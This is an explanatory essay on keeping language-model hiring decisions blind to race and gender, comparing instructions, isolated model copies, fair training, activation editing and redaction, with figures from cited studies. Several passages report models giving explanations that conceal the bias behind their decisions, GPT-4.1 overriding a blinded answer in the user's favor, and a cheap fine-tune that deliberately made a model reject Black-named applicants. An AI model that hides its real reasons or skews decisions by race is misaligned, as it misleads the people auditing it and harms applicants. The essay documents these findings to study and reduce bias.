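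The gaps between groups shrank in most cases, though not to zero. Both models still favored Black people under all three instructions, and Qwen's preference for women became slightly stronger under two of them. Sometimes an instruction reversed the bias. In a scholarship scenario, GPT-4.1 favored male applicants by 0.67 by default but disfavored them by 1.95 when asked what it would have decided without knowing. Christian and Mazor saw a similar reversal in a separate test on disputes between the user and another person. GPT-4.1 tended to side with the user, but when told not to be biased in the user's favor, it became biased against the user.

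These distances are large, but their effect on a decision depends on the starting probability. A shift of 3.85 multiplies or divides the odds by about 47, which would raise an even chance to 98% or lower it to 2%. But a shift from a log-odds of 8 to 4 lowers the probability only from 99.97% to 98%, so the applicant is accepted either way. Christian and Mazor do not report how many answers changed between "yes" and "no", so we can't tell how many people would have received a different decision. The figures for GPT-4.1 are also approximate, because OpenAI's interface gives probabilities for only the 20 most likely next words or word fragments.

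### How the gap can shrink while the answers move away

Suppose the hospital's model would narrowly reject Booker's application if it contained no sign of race. The hospital submits a Black version and a white version of the application, first without an instruction and then with one. The numbers are invented log-odds, with the probability of "yes" in brackets.

| | Black version | White version | Gap | Average distance from blinded answer |
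|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinded answer | −0.5 (38%) | −0.5 (38%) | 0 | 0 |
| No instruction | +0.1 (52%) | −0.7 (33%) | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Told to ignore race | +1.6 (83%) | +1.5 (82%) | 0.1 | 2.05 |

The instruction nearly closes the gap between the two versions, but it also changes both from a rejection to an acceptance. Something similar happened in the experiment, where asking the models what they would have decided without knowing made "yes" much more likely, particularly in scenarios where the blinded answer was "no".

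An average gap can also look small because errors in opposite directions cancel out, as they did for GPT-oss-120b in the audit of names. The distance ignores the sign of each error, so it avoids this problem.

The two measures are connected by a simple inequality. If a and b are the answers to the two versions and r is the blinded answer, then

|a − b| ≤ |a − r| + |b − r|

A small distance from the blinded answer therefore guarantees a small gap, but a small gap guarantees nothing about the distance.

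To find out whether a system treats Booker differently because of her race, a tester should run a paired audit and look at each file separately. To find out whether an instruction can replace redaction, the tester needs the distance. A shift shared by every applicant is harmless if the hospital interviews the ten highest scorers, since the applicants' ranking stays the same, but it matters a great deal if the hospital interviews everyone who gets a "yes".

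The comparison also has a weakness, because the instructed prompts include an extra or reworded sentence as well as the race and gender that the blinded ones omit. That sentence might make "yes" more likely even in a file that never mentioned race. Christian and Mazor could have measured this by adding the same instruction to the blinded scenarios, but they report no such control. *Compared to What?* (2026) uses a similar control on Tamkin and colleagues' scenarios, comparing the effect of a demographic label with the effect of paraphrasing the prompt. Until someone does the same for instructions, we don't know how much of the gap between instructed and blinded decisions comes from a failure to ignore race and how much from the wording. In either case the instruction fails to reproduce the blinded decision, but an employer could correct a pure wording effect more easily, for instance by moving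 the cutoff.

### A redacted copy in the same conversation

Christian and Mazor next gave the models the redacted text along with the original. The user presented the full scenario and asked for a version without race or gender. The researchers then inserted a correct redaction as though the model had written it, so that poor editing could not affect the results. The user then told the model to imagine it had never seen the original and to answer from the redacted text alone.

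After this, neither race nor gender significantly predicted either model's answers, so the method had worked by the usual standard of group gaps. But GPT-4.1's answers were almost twice as far from the blinded baseline as its uninstructed answers had been, and Qwen's were nearly three times as far. GPT-4.1 was more likely to say "yes" than when blinded, and Qwen was less likely to.

Christian and Mazor conclude that the models could not ignore text they had already received. The long, unusual conversation could also explain the result, and the group differences disappearing gives this explanation some support. If the models had still been relying on race and gender, at least some groups would probably have done better than others on average, unless the effects cancelled out across scenarios. Whatever the cause, an employer who asks one model to redact a file and then score it in the same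 conversation should not assume that the score is blinded. To blind it, the employer has to send the redacted text to a model that has not received the original.

### Querying a fresh copy

A language model can do this for itself if it has a tool that sends a prompt to a new copy of the same model. The copy receives only that prompt, not the earlier conversation. Christian and Mazor gave both models such a tool and recorded how often the models used it and what prompts they sent.

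| Instruction | Model | Used the tool | Calls containing gendered pronouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore race and gender | Qwen2.5-7B | 30% | 78% |
| Ignore race and gender | GPT-4.1 | 24% | 33% |
| What would you have decided without knowing? | Qwen2.5-7B | 8% | 65% |
| What would you have decided without knowing? | GPT-4.1 | 35% | 18% |

When told only not to discriminate, the models almost never used the tool. Under the two instructions in the table, GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender outright in its calls, but it often revealed gender by using "he" or "she". Qwen sometimes stated both race and gender. Some calls left out the question, as if the copy could see the earlier conversation. Under the instruction to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 made a call without gendered pronouns in only about one case in six (24% × 67%).

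The researchers therefore tested the last step separately. They gave each model the full scenario together with a correctly redacted call and the copy's answer, and measured whether the model repeated that answer. The overall probability of "yes" is then

P(yes) = P_b(yes) · P(yes | copy said yes) + P_b(no) · P(yes | copy said no)

where P_b is the probability that the blinded copy gives that answer. If the copy says "yes" 70% of the time and the model adopts either answer 95% of the time, the result is 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.05 = 68%, close to the blinded 70%. Both models did overwhelmingly adopt the copy's answer. Their final answers were closer to the blinded baseline than under any other method, and no group had a significant advantage.

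In the separate test on disputes, GPT-4.1 adopted the blinded answer in 79% of cases, and more often when it favored the user (83%) than when it did not (76%). Christian and Mazor regard the overrides as a kind of deliberate bias, which the tool makes visible by recording the blinded answer. That record is useful to an auditor even if we doubt that the bias is deliberate. But an employer who can obtain a correctly blinded answer has little reason to pass it back to a model that has the full file. Using the answer directly prevents overrides and makes the system an example of architectural isolation.

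### Better prompts and newer models

Christian and Mazor's instructions were a single sentence each, while Tamkin and colleagues' best prompts were longer and appealed to the law, so stronger prompts might do better. In *Prompting Fairness*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) developed a prompting method based on blinding. The model first decides a version of the scenario without demographic details, then receives that answer in a second prompt along with the full scenario. They tested the method on Tamkin and colleagues' scenarios and measured the gap between the most and least favored groups as a share of the higher probability, so 80% against 72% is a gap of 10%. Adding the blinded answer to an anti-discrimination instruction narrowed the gap further in all four models tested, the most capable of which was GPT-4, but no method eliminated it.

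The method works better in some settings than in others. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) found that it reduced bias when models had to work out whom a pronoun refers to, but no prompting strategy worked consistently across models. In one case, the bias score fell from 28 to 18, but accuracy also fell from 93% to 77%. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found that simple anti-bias prompts stop working once the prompt includes realistic details about the employer.

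No published study appears to have repeated Christian and Mazor's comparison on the leading models of late 2026. The closest test of discrimination on somewhat newer models is *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), which asked five models to assess how urgently emergency patients needed care. It compared a debiasing prompt with a blind condition that removed name, age and gender. With Gemini-3-Flash, the prompt cut the gap between groups by 73% without reducing accuracy. With two other models, the prompt raised the flip rate for gender, from 9.9% to 38.1% for GPT-4.1-Nano and from 12.7% to 34.3% for Mistral-Small-3.2.

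Blinding had mixed results there too. It greatly reduced the flip rate for Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-4.1-Nano, made no difference for DeepSeek-V3.1 and increased it for Mistral-Small-3.2 and Nemotron-3-Super. If blinding had made the male and female versions of a case identical, only randomness in the models' output could have produced a flip. Either that randomness was substantial or the case descriptions still contained traces of gender, which hiding a name does not necessarily remove.

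Research outside discrimination gives a better idea of how current models handle information they are supposed to disregard. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, Zhang (2026) had models speak as game characters who could not hear or understand a conversation, although its text was in the model's input. Each scene had a second version with a different secret, so Zhang could subtract lucky guesses. Eleven open-weight models used the forbidden content at rates 67 to 72 percentage points above guessing, even though most of them could correctly say what the character had perceived. Most of the proprietary models did far better. GPT-6 Sol stayed at or below 1 point and Claude Opus 5.5 at or below 5.4, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 36 in one condition.

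That is good evidence that the strongest models now follow such restrictions much more reliably than GPT-4.1 followed its instructions, but their compliance was sometimes fragile. Changing the format of the input raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's leak rate from 0 to 21 points, and a new layout alone raised one open-weight model's rate from 0 to 62. Giving the models only what the character could perceive stopped the leaks. Zhang also mainly measured whether a character mentioned or acted on a specific fact. A hiring model that never mentioned Booker's race could comply perfectly by that measure and still give her a different score because of her race.

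In a forecasting study, *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) told nine models, including GPT-5.1, to predict past events using only what was known before 2023. The instruction should have made the models no more accurate on these events than on events after their training, but it closed only 48% of the gap. Models trained to reason step by step had larger remaining gaps than the others, yet almost 99% of their written reasoning contained no reference to later information. The parallel with hiring is imperfect because the models had learned those outcomes in training, whereas Booker's name is in the prompt and an employer can delete it. Still, the result is a reason not to accept a model's explanation as proof that it ignored her name.

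None of these tests covers the harder parts of Booker's file. Christian and Mazor's prompts stated race and gender explicitly, so it was clear what the model should ignore and what a redactor should remove. An instruction to ignore race leaves unclear whether the model should also disregard Spelman College, the church or "the checks be right". A longer instruction could list them, but it would also have to specify which facts in the same sentences the model should still consider.

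## Can training or editing a model make it indifferent to the attribute?

Training changes a model's parameters, and editing changes its activations, the numbers it computes as it reads a file. Both can shrink the gap in decisions between groups, and one edit did so in realistic hiring tests where instructions had failed. But nobody has shown that a trained or edited model gives an applicant such as Keisha Booker the decision it would have given without her name. The tests also cover only names, explicit labels and a few colleges, not dialect.

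### Training on matched pairs

The simplest training method uses the same material as a paired audit. The developer copies each file in the training data, changes the name in the copy and gives both versions the same correct answer. A stricter version adds a penalty whenever the two outputs differ:

loss = prediction error + λ · |f(x) − f(x′)|

Here f(x) is the model's score for the original file, f(x′) is its score for the copy, and λ sets how much accuracy the developer will give up to bring the two scores closer. Garg and colleagues applied a penalty of this kind to a classifier of toxic comments in 2019. Like a paired audit, the penalty covers only the swaps the developer thinks of.

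Adversarial training does not need a list of swaps, but it does need to know the race of each person in the training data. One network converts a file into an internal representation and predicts the outcome from it. A second network, the adversary, learns to predict race from the same representation. The first network then trains to minimize

prediction error − λ · adversary's error

so it gains by leaving the adversary guessing. Elazar and Goldberg tested the method on text in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018). Even when the adversary's accuracy had fallen to chance, a new classifier trained on the same representations recovered the attribute substantially better than chance. The adversary's failure had shown only that one particular adversary had failed.

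Consistency training teaches a model to answer a full prompt as it would answer a version without the biasing information. In hiring, the training target would be the blinded baseline. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* that this requires a clean version of the prompt and a model that behaves well on it. An employer who had a clean version of Booker's file could score that instead.

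### Equal rewards for paired prompts

Demir and colleagues' own method is for open-ended answers, where requiring identical wording would be too strict. It builds on reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to a prompt, a separate reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely.

The reward model can itself introduce bias. Demir and colleagues had theirs score identical answers under prompts that differed only in race or gender. It scored the answer higher under the white prompt than the Black one in 69% of comparisons, and higher under the male prompt than the female one in 74%. A bonus that applies equally to every answer to a prompt does no harm, because standard training only compares answers to the same prompt. But the reward model also gave higher scores to answers written for the person in the prompt, which teaches the model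 being trained to write differently for different groups.

The new method therefore compares the answers to two matched prompts, x and x′. Its basic version penalizes the difference between their average rewards, μ and μ′:

L = ½(μ − μ′)²

Suppose answers to the woman's prompt score 6 on average and answers to the man's score 5. With the correction strength at 0.1, an answer to the woman's prompt that scored 8 loses about 0.1 × (6 − 5) × (8 − 6) = 0.2 of its training reward. An answer to the man's prompt that scored 7 gains the same amount, so training pulls the two averages together.

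However, a 6 under one prompt and a 5 under another may not be comparable, because reward models learn only to rank answers to the same prompt. The final version scores both sets of answers under the same prompt, after a rule τ has exchanged words such as "she" and "he":

L = ½(E[r(x, y)] − E[r(x, τ(y′))])² + ½(E[r(x′, y′)] − E[r(x′, τ(y))])²

Here r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x, and E is the average. Any fixed bonus attached to a prompt now cancels out.

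Demir and colleagues built 2,582 pairs of prompts, 1,636 that differ in race and 946 that differ in gender. In 1,737 pairs, both prompts should get the same answer, as with a request for cooking instructions. In 379, the answers should differ, as with a request for notable female or male filmmakers. In the other 466, the answers may be the same or different. For the main experiment, they trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, only on the pairs that should get the same answer.

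Ordinary reward training made the model more helpful but also more biased, leaving it with the largest gap on Tamkin and colleagues' yes-or-no scenarios. All the paired methods slowed the growth of bias, but none prevented it, and the basic version ended with a far larger gap than the starting model. The final version did best on open-ended answers, which three language models judged for differences in substance, tone, assumed ability and unnecessary comments about the person. The judges' agreement, corrected for chance, was only fair.

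In a further experiment, Demir and colleagues mixed in prompts where the attribute matters. The final version ended with the same gap on the yes-or-no scenarios as ordinary training, which is less encouraging for hiring. Success on one format also does not guarantee success on the other. A variant that matched the model's next-word predictions did well on yes-or-no questions, but it gave a female change-management executive the task of promoting gender inclusion and did not give it to a male one. The training pairs and the swapping rule both rely on explicit words such as "Black" and "she", so the experiment does not show how well the method would work for Booker's name, college or dialect.

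### Removing a direction from the activations

Editing relies on the observation that a concept often corresponds to a direction in a model's activations. An activation is the list of thousands of numbers that represents a word or word fragment at a given layer, and it can be pictured as a point in space. To find a race direction, a researcher runs the model on texts with White names and texts with Black names, then subtracts one group's average activation from the other's. The position of a new activation along that direction indicates which group the text resembles.

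Concept erasure removes this information. Iterative nullspace projection, which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute. A linear classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a cutoff. If w is the direction of the weights, scaled to length 1, the method replaces each activation x with

x − (w · x)w

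and then trains a new classifier on what remains. It repeats these steps until no linear classifier succeeds. LEACE, from Belrose and colleagues (2023), needs only one step. It makes the average activation the same for every group, which is exactly the condition under which a linear classifier learns nothing about the attribute, and it does so with the smallest possible change.

This guarantee covers only linear classifiers. Suppose each file is represented by two numbers. Files from group A are (1, 1) or (−1, −1), equally often, and files from group B are (1, −1) or (−1, 1), equally often. Both groups average (0, 0), so LEACE removes nothing. Logistic regression, a linear classifier, can do no better than give every file a 50% chance of belonging to group A. But multiplying the two numbers gives 1 for every file in group A and −1 for every file in group B. A language model's layers can compute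 more than weighted sums, so a later layer could use this pattern.

The guarantee also covers only the edited layer and only text similar to the text used to compute the averages. If the edit changes one layer at one position, later layers can pick up the name again from the unedited positions.

Matching women's and men's activations on more than their averages does not always reduce the gap in how a classifier treats the two groups. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) changed the gender information in three models' activations, then measured how evenly a classifier recognized women's and men's professions. For BERT, an older language model, matching the groups' averages left a gap of 0.109. Also matching how the activation values vary together left a larger gap of 0.154, while the paper's own nonlinear method left a gap of 0.105.

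A reduction in a model's measured internal bias also does not necessarily carry over to its outputs. *Fair on the Surface?* (2026) removed a demographic direction from the five most gender-sensitive layers of two language models used to make recommendations. Internal bias fell by a factor of three to eight, but the recommendations remained sensitive to the user's demographics. An edit to a hiring model therefore has to be tested on the model's hiring decisions.

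### Realistic prompts bring the bias back

Karvonen and Marks ran that test in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They took 111 real résumés of IT workers, varied the names and pronouns, and asked models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a short legal reminder to several paragraphs on fair hiring. Unless stated otherwise, their results are averages over the four instructions.

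With a bare prompt, the instructions appeared to work, and race gaps stayed at about 2 points or less. Karvonen and Marks then added the employer's name, the job's location and a description of company culture from Meta's careers page. With these details, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed race gaps of 6 to 9 points, and Mistral Small 24B's gap rose from 2 points to between 11 and 12. Under individual instructions, the gaps reached almost 15 points.

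The bias favored Black and female candidates. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language in Meta's text caused it, but deleting that language left gaps of similar size. They do not establish why context has this effect. Still, the effect helps explain why Gao and colleagues' plain prompts produced race gaps of only about a point or less in most recent models.

Asking for a brief explanation before the answer removed the race gap for Gemini in the Meta setting, but the published rates still show a gap of almost 4 points for GPT-4o. Larger gaps returned when the prompt also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

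Keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o found no explanation that gave race or gender as a reason. Karvonen and Marks also examined 63 résumés on which Claude Sonnet 4's decision changed with the candidate's identity, and found none there either. In one case, the model recommended "Tamika Williams" because her government IT skills would transfer, but rejected the same résumé under the name "Todd Baker", citing a lack of experience at modern technology companies.

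Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) reused these résumés in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, pairing them with job descriptions to make 1,336 inputs for seven models. They again found gaps of about 3 to 5 points in favor of women and Black candidates, which the models' reasoning rarely mentioned. But for one version of the race cue, six of the seven models cited race in more than 30% of the changed decisions, too often for the researchers to count the bias as hidden. An employer who reads the explanations may therefore catch some bias, but not reliably.

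### Affine concept editing

Karvonen and Marks's remedy is affine concept editing, which moves every activation to a neutral point between two groups. They built the edit from Tamkin and colleagues' short synthetic scenarios and tested it on the real résumés. At each layer, it works as follows:

1. Average the activations for the two groups, giving r₊ and r₋.
2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each number by its standard deviation and scale the result to length 1. This gives the direction u.
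3. Find the midpoint of the two averages along that direction: b = ½(r₊ · u + r₋ · u).
4. As the model reads a résumé, replace each activation v with v′ = v − (v · u − b)u.

If the two averages lie at 4 and 2 along u, the midpoint is 3. An activation at 2.3 moves up by 0.7 and one at 4.4 moves down by 1.4, so both end at 3. Karvonen and Marks also tried setting the value to zero, but this damaged the Gemma-3 models so badly that they stopped giving valid answers. The final edit changes race and gender together, at every layer and every word position.

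This edit does not meet LEACE's condition, so the case for it depends on its results. Dividing by the standard deviations in step 2 usually tilts u away from the difference between the group averages, so part of that difference remains in other directions. The race and gender edits also interfere with each other slightly unless their directions are perpendicular.

The table shows those results with Meta's company description. The gaps are calculated from the published acceptance rates, and a negative gap means the model favored Black candidates. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge across many subjects.

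| Model | Race gap from names, before → after (points) | Race gap from colleges, before → after (points) | Share accepted in the names test, before → after | Change in MMLU score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | −11.6 → +0.6 | −7.6 → +1.0 | 39.7% → 32.9% | −0.10 |
| Gemma-2 27B | −2.1 → +0.5 | −2.3 → −0.3 | 79.6% → 79.3% | −0.48 |
| Gemma-3 27B | −3.8 → −0.5 | −2.6 → −1.0 | 83.1% → 86.7% | −1.11 |
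| Gemma-3 12B | −10.3 → −0.2 | −7.6 → +2.1 | 53.5% → 67.0% | −3.71 |

In every setting Karvonen and Marks tested, the average gaps after editing stayed below 2.5 points. But under individual instructions, Gemma-3 12B still had a race gap of 4.5 points in the college test and a gender gap of 5.4 points in the names test. Each group's rate under one instruction is based on 222 answers, so the smallest gaps in the table represent only a few decisions.

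For the college test, Karvonen and Marks added a line to anonymized résumés about membership in the alumni network of a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a predominantly White one (Georgetown or Emory). The models favored candidates from the historically Black colleges, and the edit shrank the gap even though its directions came from data unrelated to these colleges. This is the best evidence that the edit acts on something more general than a list of names. In Booker's case, it might neutralize the racial signal in "Spelman College" while keeping her economics degree. Deleting her name would not remove that signal.

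Karvonen and Marks report no comparison with an edit along a random direction, so some of the improvement could come from disturbing the model in general. The results for Gemma-3 12B give reason to suspect this. Before the edit, it accepted 48% of White-named candidates and 59% of Black-named ones. Afterwards it accepted 67% of both. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to correcting bias, but removing a preference for one group should leave the common rate somewhere between 48% and 59%. The edit seems to have made this model more lenient toward both groups. Mistral's results fit their explanation better, since its acceptance rate for Black-named candidates fell from 46% to 33%, close to its original 34% for White-named candidates.

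A smaller gap does not guarantee decisions closer to the blinded baseline, as Christian and Mazor found for instructions. Karvonen and Marks do not compare the edited model's decisions with its decisions on résumés without names, and they report no flip rates. A stable MMLU score also doesn't show that the edited model still recognizes the better payroll analyst.

The edit itself appears to have no published replication. Arcuschin and colleagues repeated the test for bias but not the remedy.

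### An edit that did not carry over

Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, had much less success moving an edit from one prompt to another. They had two small models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, decide on university admissions and job offers from a name and three qualifications. Anti-bias instructions failed badly, and several made Gemma reject every applicant.

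Nguyen and Tan did not subtract group averages. They used distributed alignment search, which looks for a part of the activation that controls how race affects the decision. It combines the activations of two applicants, t and s:

H′ = P⊥H(t) + P · H(s)

P keeps the part of an activation that lies inside a candidate subspace (a set of directions), and P⊥ keeps the rest. The search adjusts the subspace to make the combined activation produce the decision that applicant t would have received under applicant s's name. In Gemma, it produced that decision up to 85% of the time. To remove the bias, Nguyen and Tan replaced the part inside the subspace with its average across races.

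The measure of bias was how much the decision varied when the same qualifications appeared under names from four racial groups. The edit reduced bias in Gemma by 57% for admissions and 38% for hiring. Using the subspace from the admissions task on hiring prompts reduced bias by 63%. But when the admissions profile appeared as a bulleted list instead of sentences, the same edit reduced the acceptance rate from 41% to about 4%. Bias also fell, but decisions can't vary much between groups when the model rejects nearly everyone. In Llama, the edit reduced bias in admissions but not in hiring.

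Several differences could explain why Karvonen and Marks's edit transferred better, including its size. Nguyen and Tan's subspace had 500 of Gemma's 2,048 dimensions, while Karvonen and Marks changed one direction per attribute at each layer. A 500-dimensional subspace probably holds much besides race, and deleting a random subspace of the same size made Gemma reject every applicant in the original tasks. But size can't be the full explanation, because Nguyen and Tan's subspace did transfer from admissions to hiring.

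The training material may matter more. Nguyen and Tan learned their subspace from one sentence template, and their admissions and hiring prompts used almost the same wording. Karvonen and Marks took their directions from scenarios on many subjects, so those directions are less likely to include features of one layout. They also worked on full résumés, a larger change of format than turning a sentence into a list.

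The position of the edit could also contribute. Nguyen and Tan changed only the last word position at one layer, where the model is about to answer and race may already be mixed with its decision. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (Fuentes and Mueller, 2026) describes one way this could happen. In three small models, stating a user's race, gender or income shifted an internal score for the user's expertise, often without a matching change in the complexity of the models' answers. This score can influence hiring. When Fuentes and Mueller pushed Llama-3-8B's activations toward "novice", the share of IT candidates it would hire fell from 95% to 41%. If a name has already lowered the model's estimate of Booker's competence, removing race from a later layer comes too late to prevent this. An edit at every layer can remove race before it affects the estimate.

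No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, and model size differed too. A test on a different kind of model somewhat supports the idea that race directions can transfer. In *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026) edited a model that makes predictions from tables. They used two tasks, predicting urinary tract infections in young children and predicting reoffending by criminal defendants. In all four transfers between the tasks, a race direction from one reduced the effect of race in the other. But one direction increased the effect on its own dataset, and they report no random direction for comparison.

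They also conclude that the edit mainly reduced the direct effect of race and left its effects through correlated features largely in place. Their calculation doesn't quite support this, because it separates effects by whether they pass through the edited layer, not by whether they pass through a feature such as prior offenses. It therefore remains unclear how such an edit changes a model's use of proxies in a table.

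### What happens after an update

A model can treat two groups equally while still holding the information it would need to treat them differently. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) examined such a case in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, a preliminary draft by two Bank of England researchers. They tested Gemma-3-12B on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that were identical except that one had a White name and the other a Black name. The model approved 27.3% of the White-named applications and 27.1% of the Black-named ones, and its decision changed in only 22 pairs. Yet the average difference between the two sets of activations grew from layer to layer until the last, where it almost disappeared.

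To test whether this difference could affect decisions, they added multiples of it to the middle layers. This turned nearly all of 32 approved White-named applications into denials, while the opposite shift turned few denied Black-named applications into approvals. In another model, Qwen2.5-14B, Black-named applications were more sensitive.

The strongest push was 40 times the ordinary difference, so the experiment shows the effect the information could have on decisions, not the effect it normally has. As a check, Tripathy and Buckmann repeated the test with differences between names from the same racial group, which changed far fewer decisions. But those differences were also much smaller, so the check does not fully separate the effect of race from the effect of a stronger push.

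The researchers then trained the model to reject applicants with Black names. Changing 5,888 of its 12 billion parameters, using 500 pairs of applications, was enough to make it consistently biased. The computing cost less than a dollar. Because the researchers introduced the bias deliberately, the result does not show that a routine update would bring bias back. But an employer who fine-tunes a model on past hiring decisions may unknowingly train it on biased choices, and an audit done before the update would not reveal the change.

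The directions and midpoints used in an edit are computed for one set of parameters. Updating the model can change them, so the employer would have to compute them again and repeat the tests.

### Access, categories and missing directions

Many employers can't edit their model, because editing requires access to its internal computations. Karvonen and Marks measured bias in commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but could edit only the four open-weight models in their study. An employer who rents a closed model would depend on the provider to make the edit and keep it in place.

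The edit also covered only two racial groups and two genders. It used no separate direction for Black women, who may face a bias that differs from the sum of the race and gender effects. Adding Hispanic or Asian candidates would require more directions, and each edit risks removing information relevant to the job.

Each new attribute also needs labeled examples of text from people with and without it. A researcher could write such examples for religion or disability, but a direction learned from explicit statements might miss indirect clues such as the gap in Booker's work history or her church's bookkeeping. Using real applicants' data would require labels for their protected attributes, which carries its own legal risks.

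Dialect is the most important missing case because models react to it so strongly. A race direction based on names may not capture it. In Törnberg's tests, names and dialect moved hireability ratings in opposite directions, which would be surprising if both worked through the same internal signal. Hofmann and colleagues' 2,019 matched tweets could be used to find a separate dialect direction, but none of these experiments tried one on hiring decisions. Editing out that direction might also remove the model's ability to judge formal writing.

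## How is a decision component kept from seeing the proxies?

The mildest form of architectural isolation deletes a few fields from a database record, and the strictest reduces the whole application to a short form and scores only that form. Stricter designs let fewer proxies through, but they discard more evidence about the applicant and depend on an earlier component that reads much more of the file than the decision component does.

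### Dropping fields

An application portal usually stores the name, address, phone number and date of birth in separate fields. An engineer can leave those fields out of the record that goes to the scorer. This is simple and reliable because the program doesn't have to interpret any text.

*AutoScreen-FW* (2026), a study of résumé screening in Japan, removed much more. It collected 1,655 résumés with ten categories of information each and kept two, the written content and the position applied for. It dropped details such as the university because they had no direct bearing on the quality of the résumé. It also renamed the files, because the filenames included the companies people had applied to. Employers have a similar problem when a filename contains the applicant's name, which can suggest race or gender, as in "Keisha_Booker_resume.pdf".

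Dropping fields from the record leaves the same details in the documents. Booker's name disappears, but she signs her cover letter, and her résumé has her address at the top.

### Masking words in free text

Redaction software finds identifying words in a text and replaces them with placeholders. Pattern matching finds items with a predictable form, such as phone numbers, or items on a list, such as street names. Named entity recognition uses a trained model to label words as people, places or organizations, so it can catch names that are not on any list.

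*Blind Justice* (Chohlas-Wood, Nudell and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that combines the two to hide race from prosecutors deciding whether to charge a suspect. It masks stated race, hair and eye color, names, nicknames and locations in police reports. It also masks officers' names, because a prosecutor may remember where an officer works. The program uses context to decide what to mask, so it masks "Black" in "Black male" but not in "black car", and a street name only after a number or before a word such as "road". Labels such as "[Victim 1]" replace the names so that the reader can still follow who did what.

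To test the program, a member of the research team redacted 30 reports by hand. The program caught 97% of the details it should have masked (its recall), and 93% of its masks were correct (its precision). The two figures can't both come from a simple count, because the program made 2,995 redactions and the annotator 2,994, which would make recall and precision almost equal. Each report needed about 100 redactions, so even if the recall figure is right, the program missed about three details per report on average. A single missed surname can reveal what the other redactions were meant to hide, though a missed eye color may reveal little.

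Masking systems miss some groups' names more often than others'. In *Behind the Mask*, Mansfield, Paullada and Howell (2022) tested three off-the-shelf masking systems and found the highest error rates for names associated with Black and Asian or Pacific Islander people. A masking system may therefore fail most often for the applicants it is supposed to protect.

Language models have a related weakness. Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, tested twelve of them on more than 12,000 real but unusual names, each one letter away from a word for something else, as "Albanir" is from "Albania". Recall was 20 to 40% lower than for more recognizable names, though newer models generally did better. The models missed more names when the text included something that resembled an instruction, such as a request to keep a term intact. In Clio,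 Anthropic's tool for analyzing conversations with its Claude models, such text could make an ambiguous name four times as likely to slip through. A cover letter that asks the reader to spell the applicant's name exactly as written might have the same effect.

Masking can also remove too much. If Booker lists the payroll program Sage among her skills, a name detector may mistake it for a first name and delete it.

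Which proxies remain also depends on what the employer chooses to mask. *Prioritize, Don't Decide* (Mohammadi, Sparla and colleagues, 2026) describes a CV sorter used by a Dutch platform for academic jobs. The sorter masks names, contact details, addresses, birth dates and national identity numbers, but deliberately keeps institution names because they help to judge relevance. Under that policy, "Spelman College" would stay in Booker's file. Languages, hobbies and volunteering usually remain too, as they did in the résumés of *Small Changes, Big Impact*.

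### Rewriting the text

Masking can't remove a dialect, because the dialect is in the grammar. A language model could instead rewrite every cover letter in standard English, but the rewrite can change what an applicant claims.

Booker wrote, "When I run payroll, the checks be right." In African American English, this "be" means that something happens regularly. Changing it to "the checks are right" loses part of that meaning, and "the checks are always right" overstates it. A rewriter can also introduce its own bias. If it had the stereotypes that Hofmann and colleagues found, it might describe Booker's achievements in weaker words.

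The hospital would have to rewrite every letter, since rewriting only some would single out the applicants who wrote them. It would also lose evidence of how applicants write. If the job calls for formal writing, a separate writing test would be fairer than judging the grammar of a cover letter.

*Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) applied a similar idea to German résumés written by language models. The researchers anonymized the résumés, made the language gender-neutral, and then trained classifiers to predict gender and ethnicity from the remaining text. Such a classifier can detect leaks but not altered qualifications. To catch those, the hospital would need to have someone uninvolved in the decision compare the claims in a sample of letters before and after rewriting.

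### Extracting facts into a fixed form

With a fixed form, the employer lists what the scorer may receive instead of what to delete. Everything else stays out, including proxies that nobody anticipated. Booker's form might record six years of payroll experience, a relevant degree, knowledge of Sage and some volunteer bookkeeping. It has no field for the name of her college or church. If it records total years of experience but no dates, it also hides the eleven-month gap.

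A field for "other relevant information" would weaken this protection, because an extractor could write "active in her church" there. Passing on the original text also weakens it. In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025), which used about 10,000 real candidate-job pairs, a parser removed personal details and sorted each résumé into lists of skills, experience and education. But it also passed on the full masked text, so the lists made the files more uniform without limiting what the scoring models could read.

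The form also excludes merits that its designer didn't think of. If Booker's letter explains how she traced an error in overtime pay, that achievement is lost unless the form has a field for it. A field such as "problem-solving: strong, average or weak" would capture it, but the extractor would have to choose the rating, and a name or dialect can influence that choice.

### Scoring only the form

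A fixed rule can then score the form. If the rule gives two points for each year in payroll and five for a relevant degree, Booker gets 17. Alternatively, a language model can score the form in a new conversation. It can weigh combinations of facts that a simple rule leaves out, but its answers may vary from one run to the next.

A fixed rule also makes the system easier to test. Let x be Booker's file, x′ the same file under another name, e the extractor and d the rule. The decision can change only if the form changes, so

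P(d(e(x)) ≠ d(e(x′))) ≤ P(e(x) ≠ e(x′))

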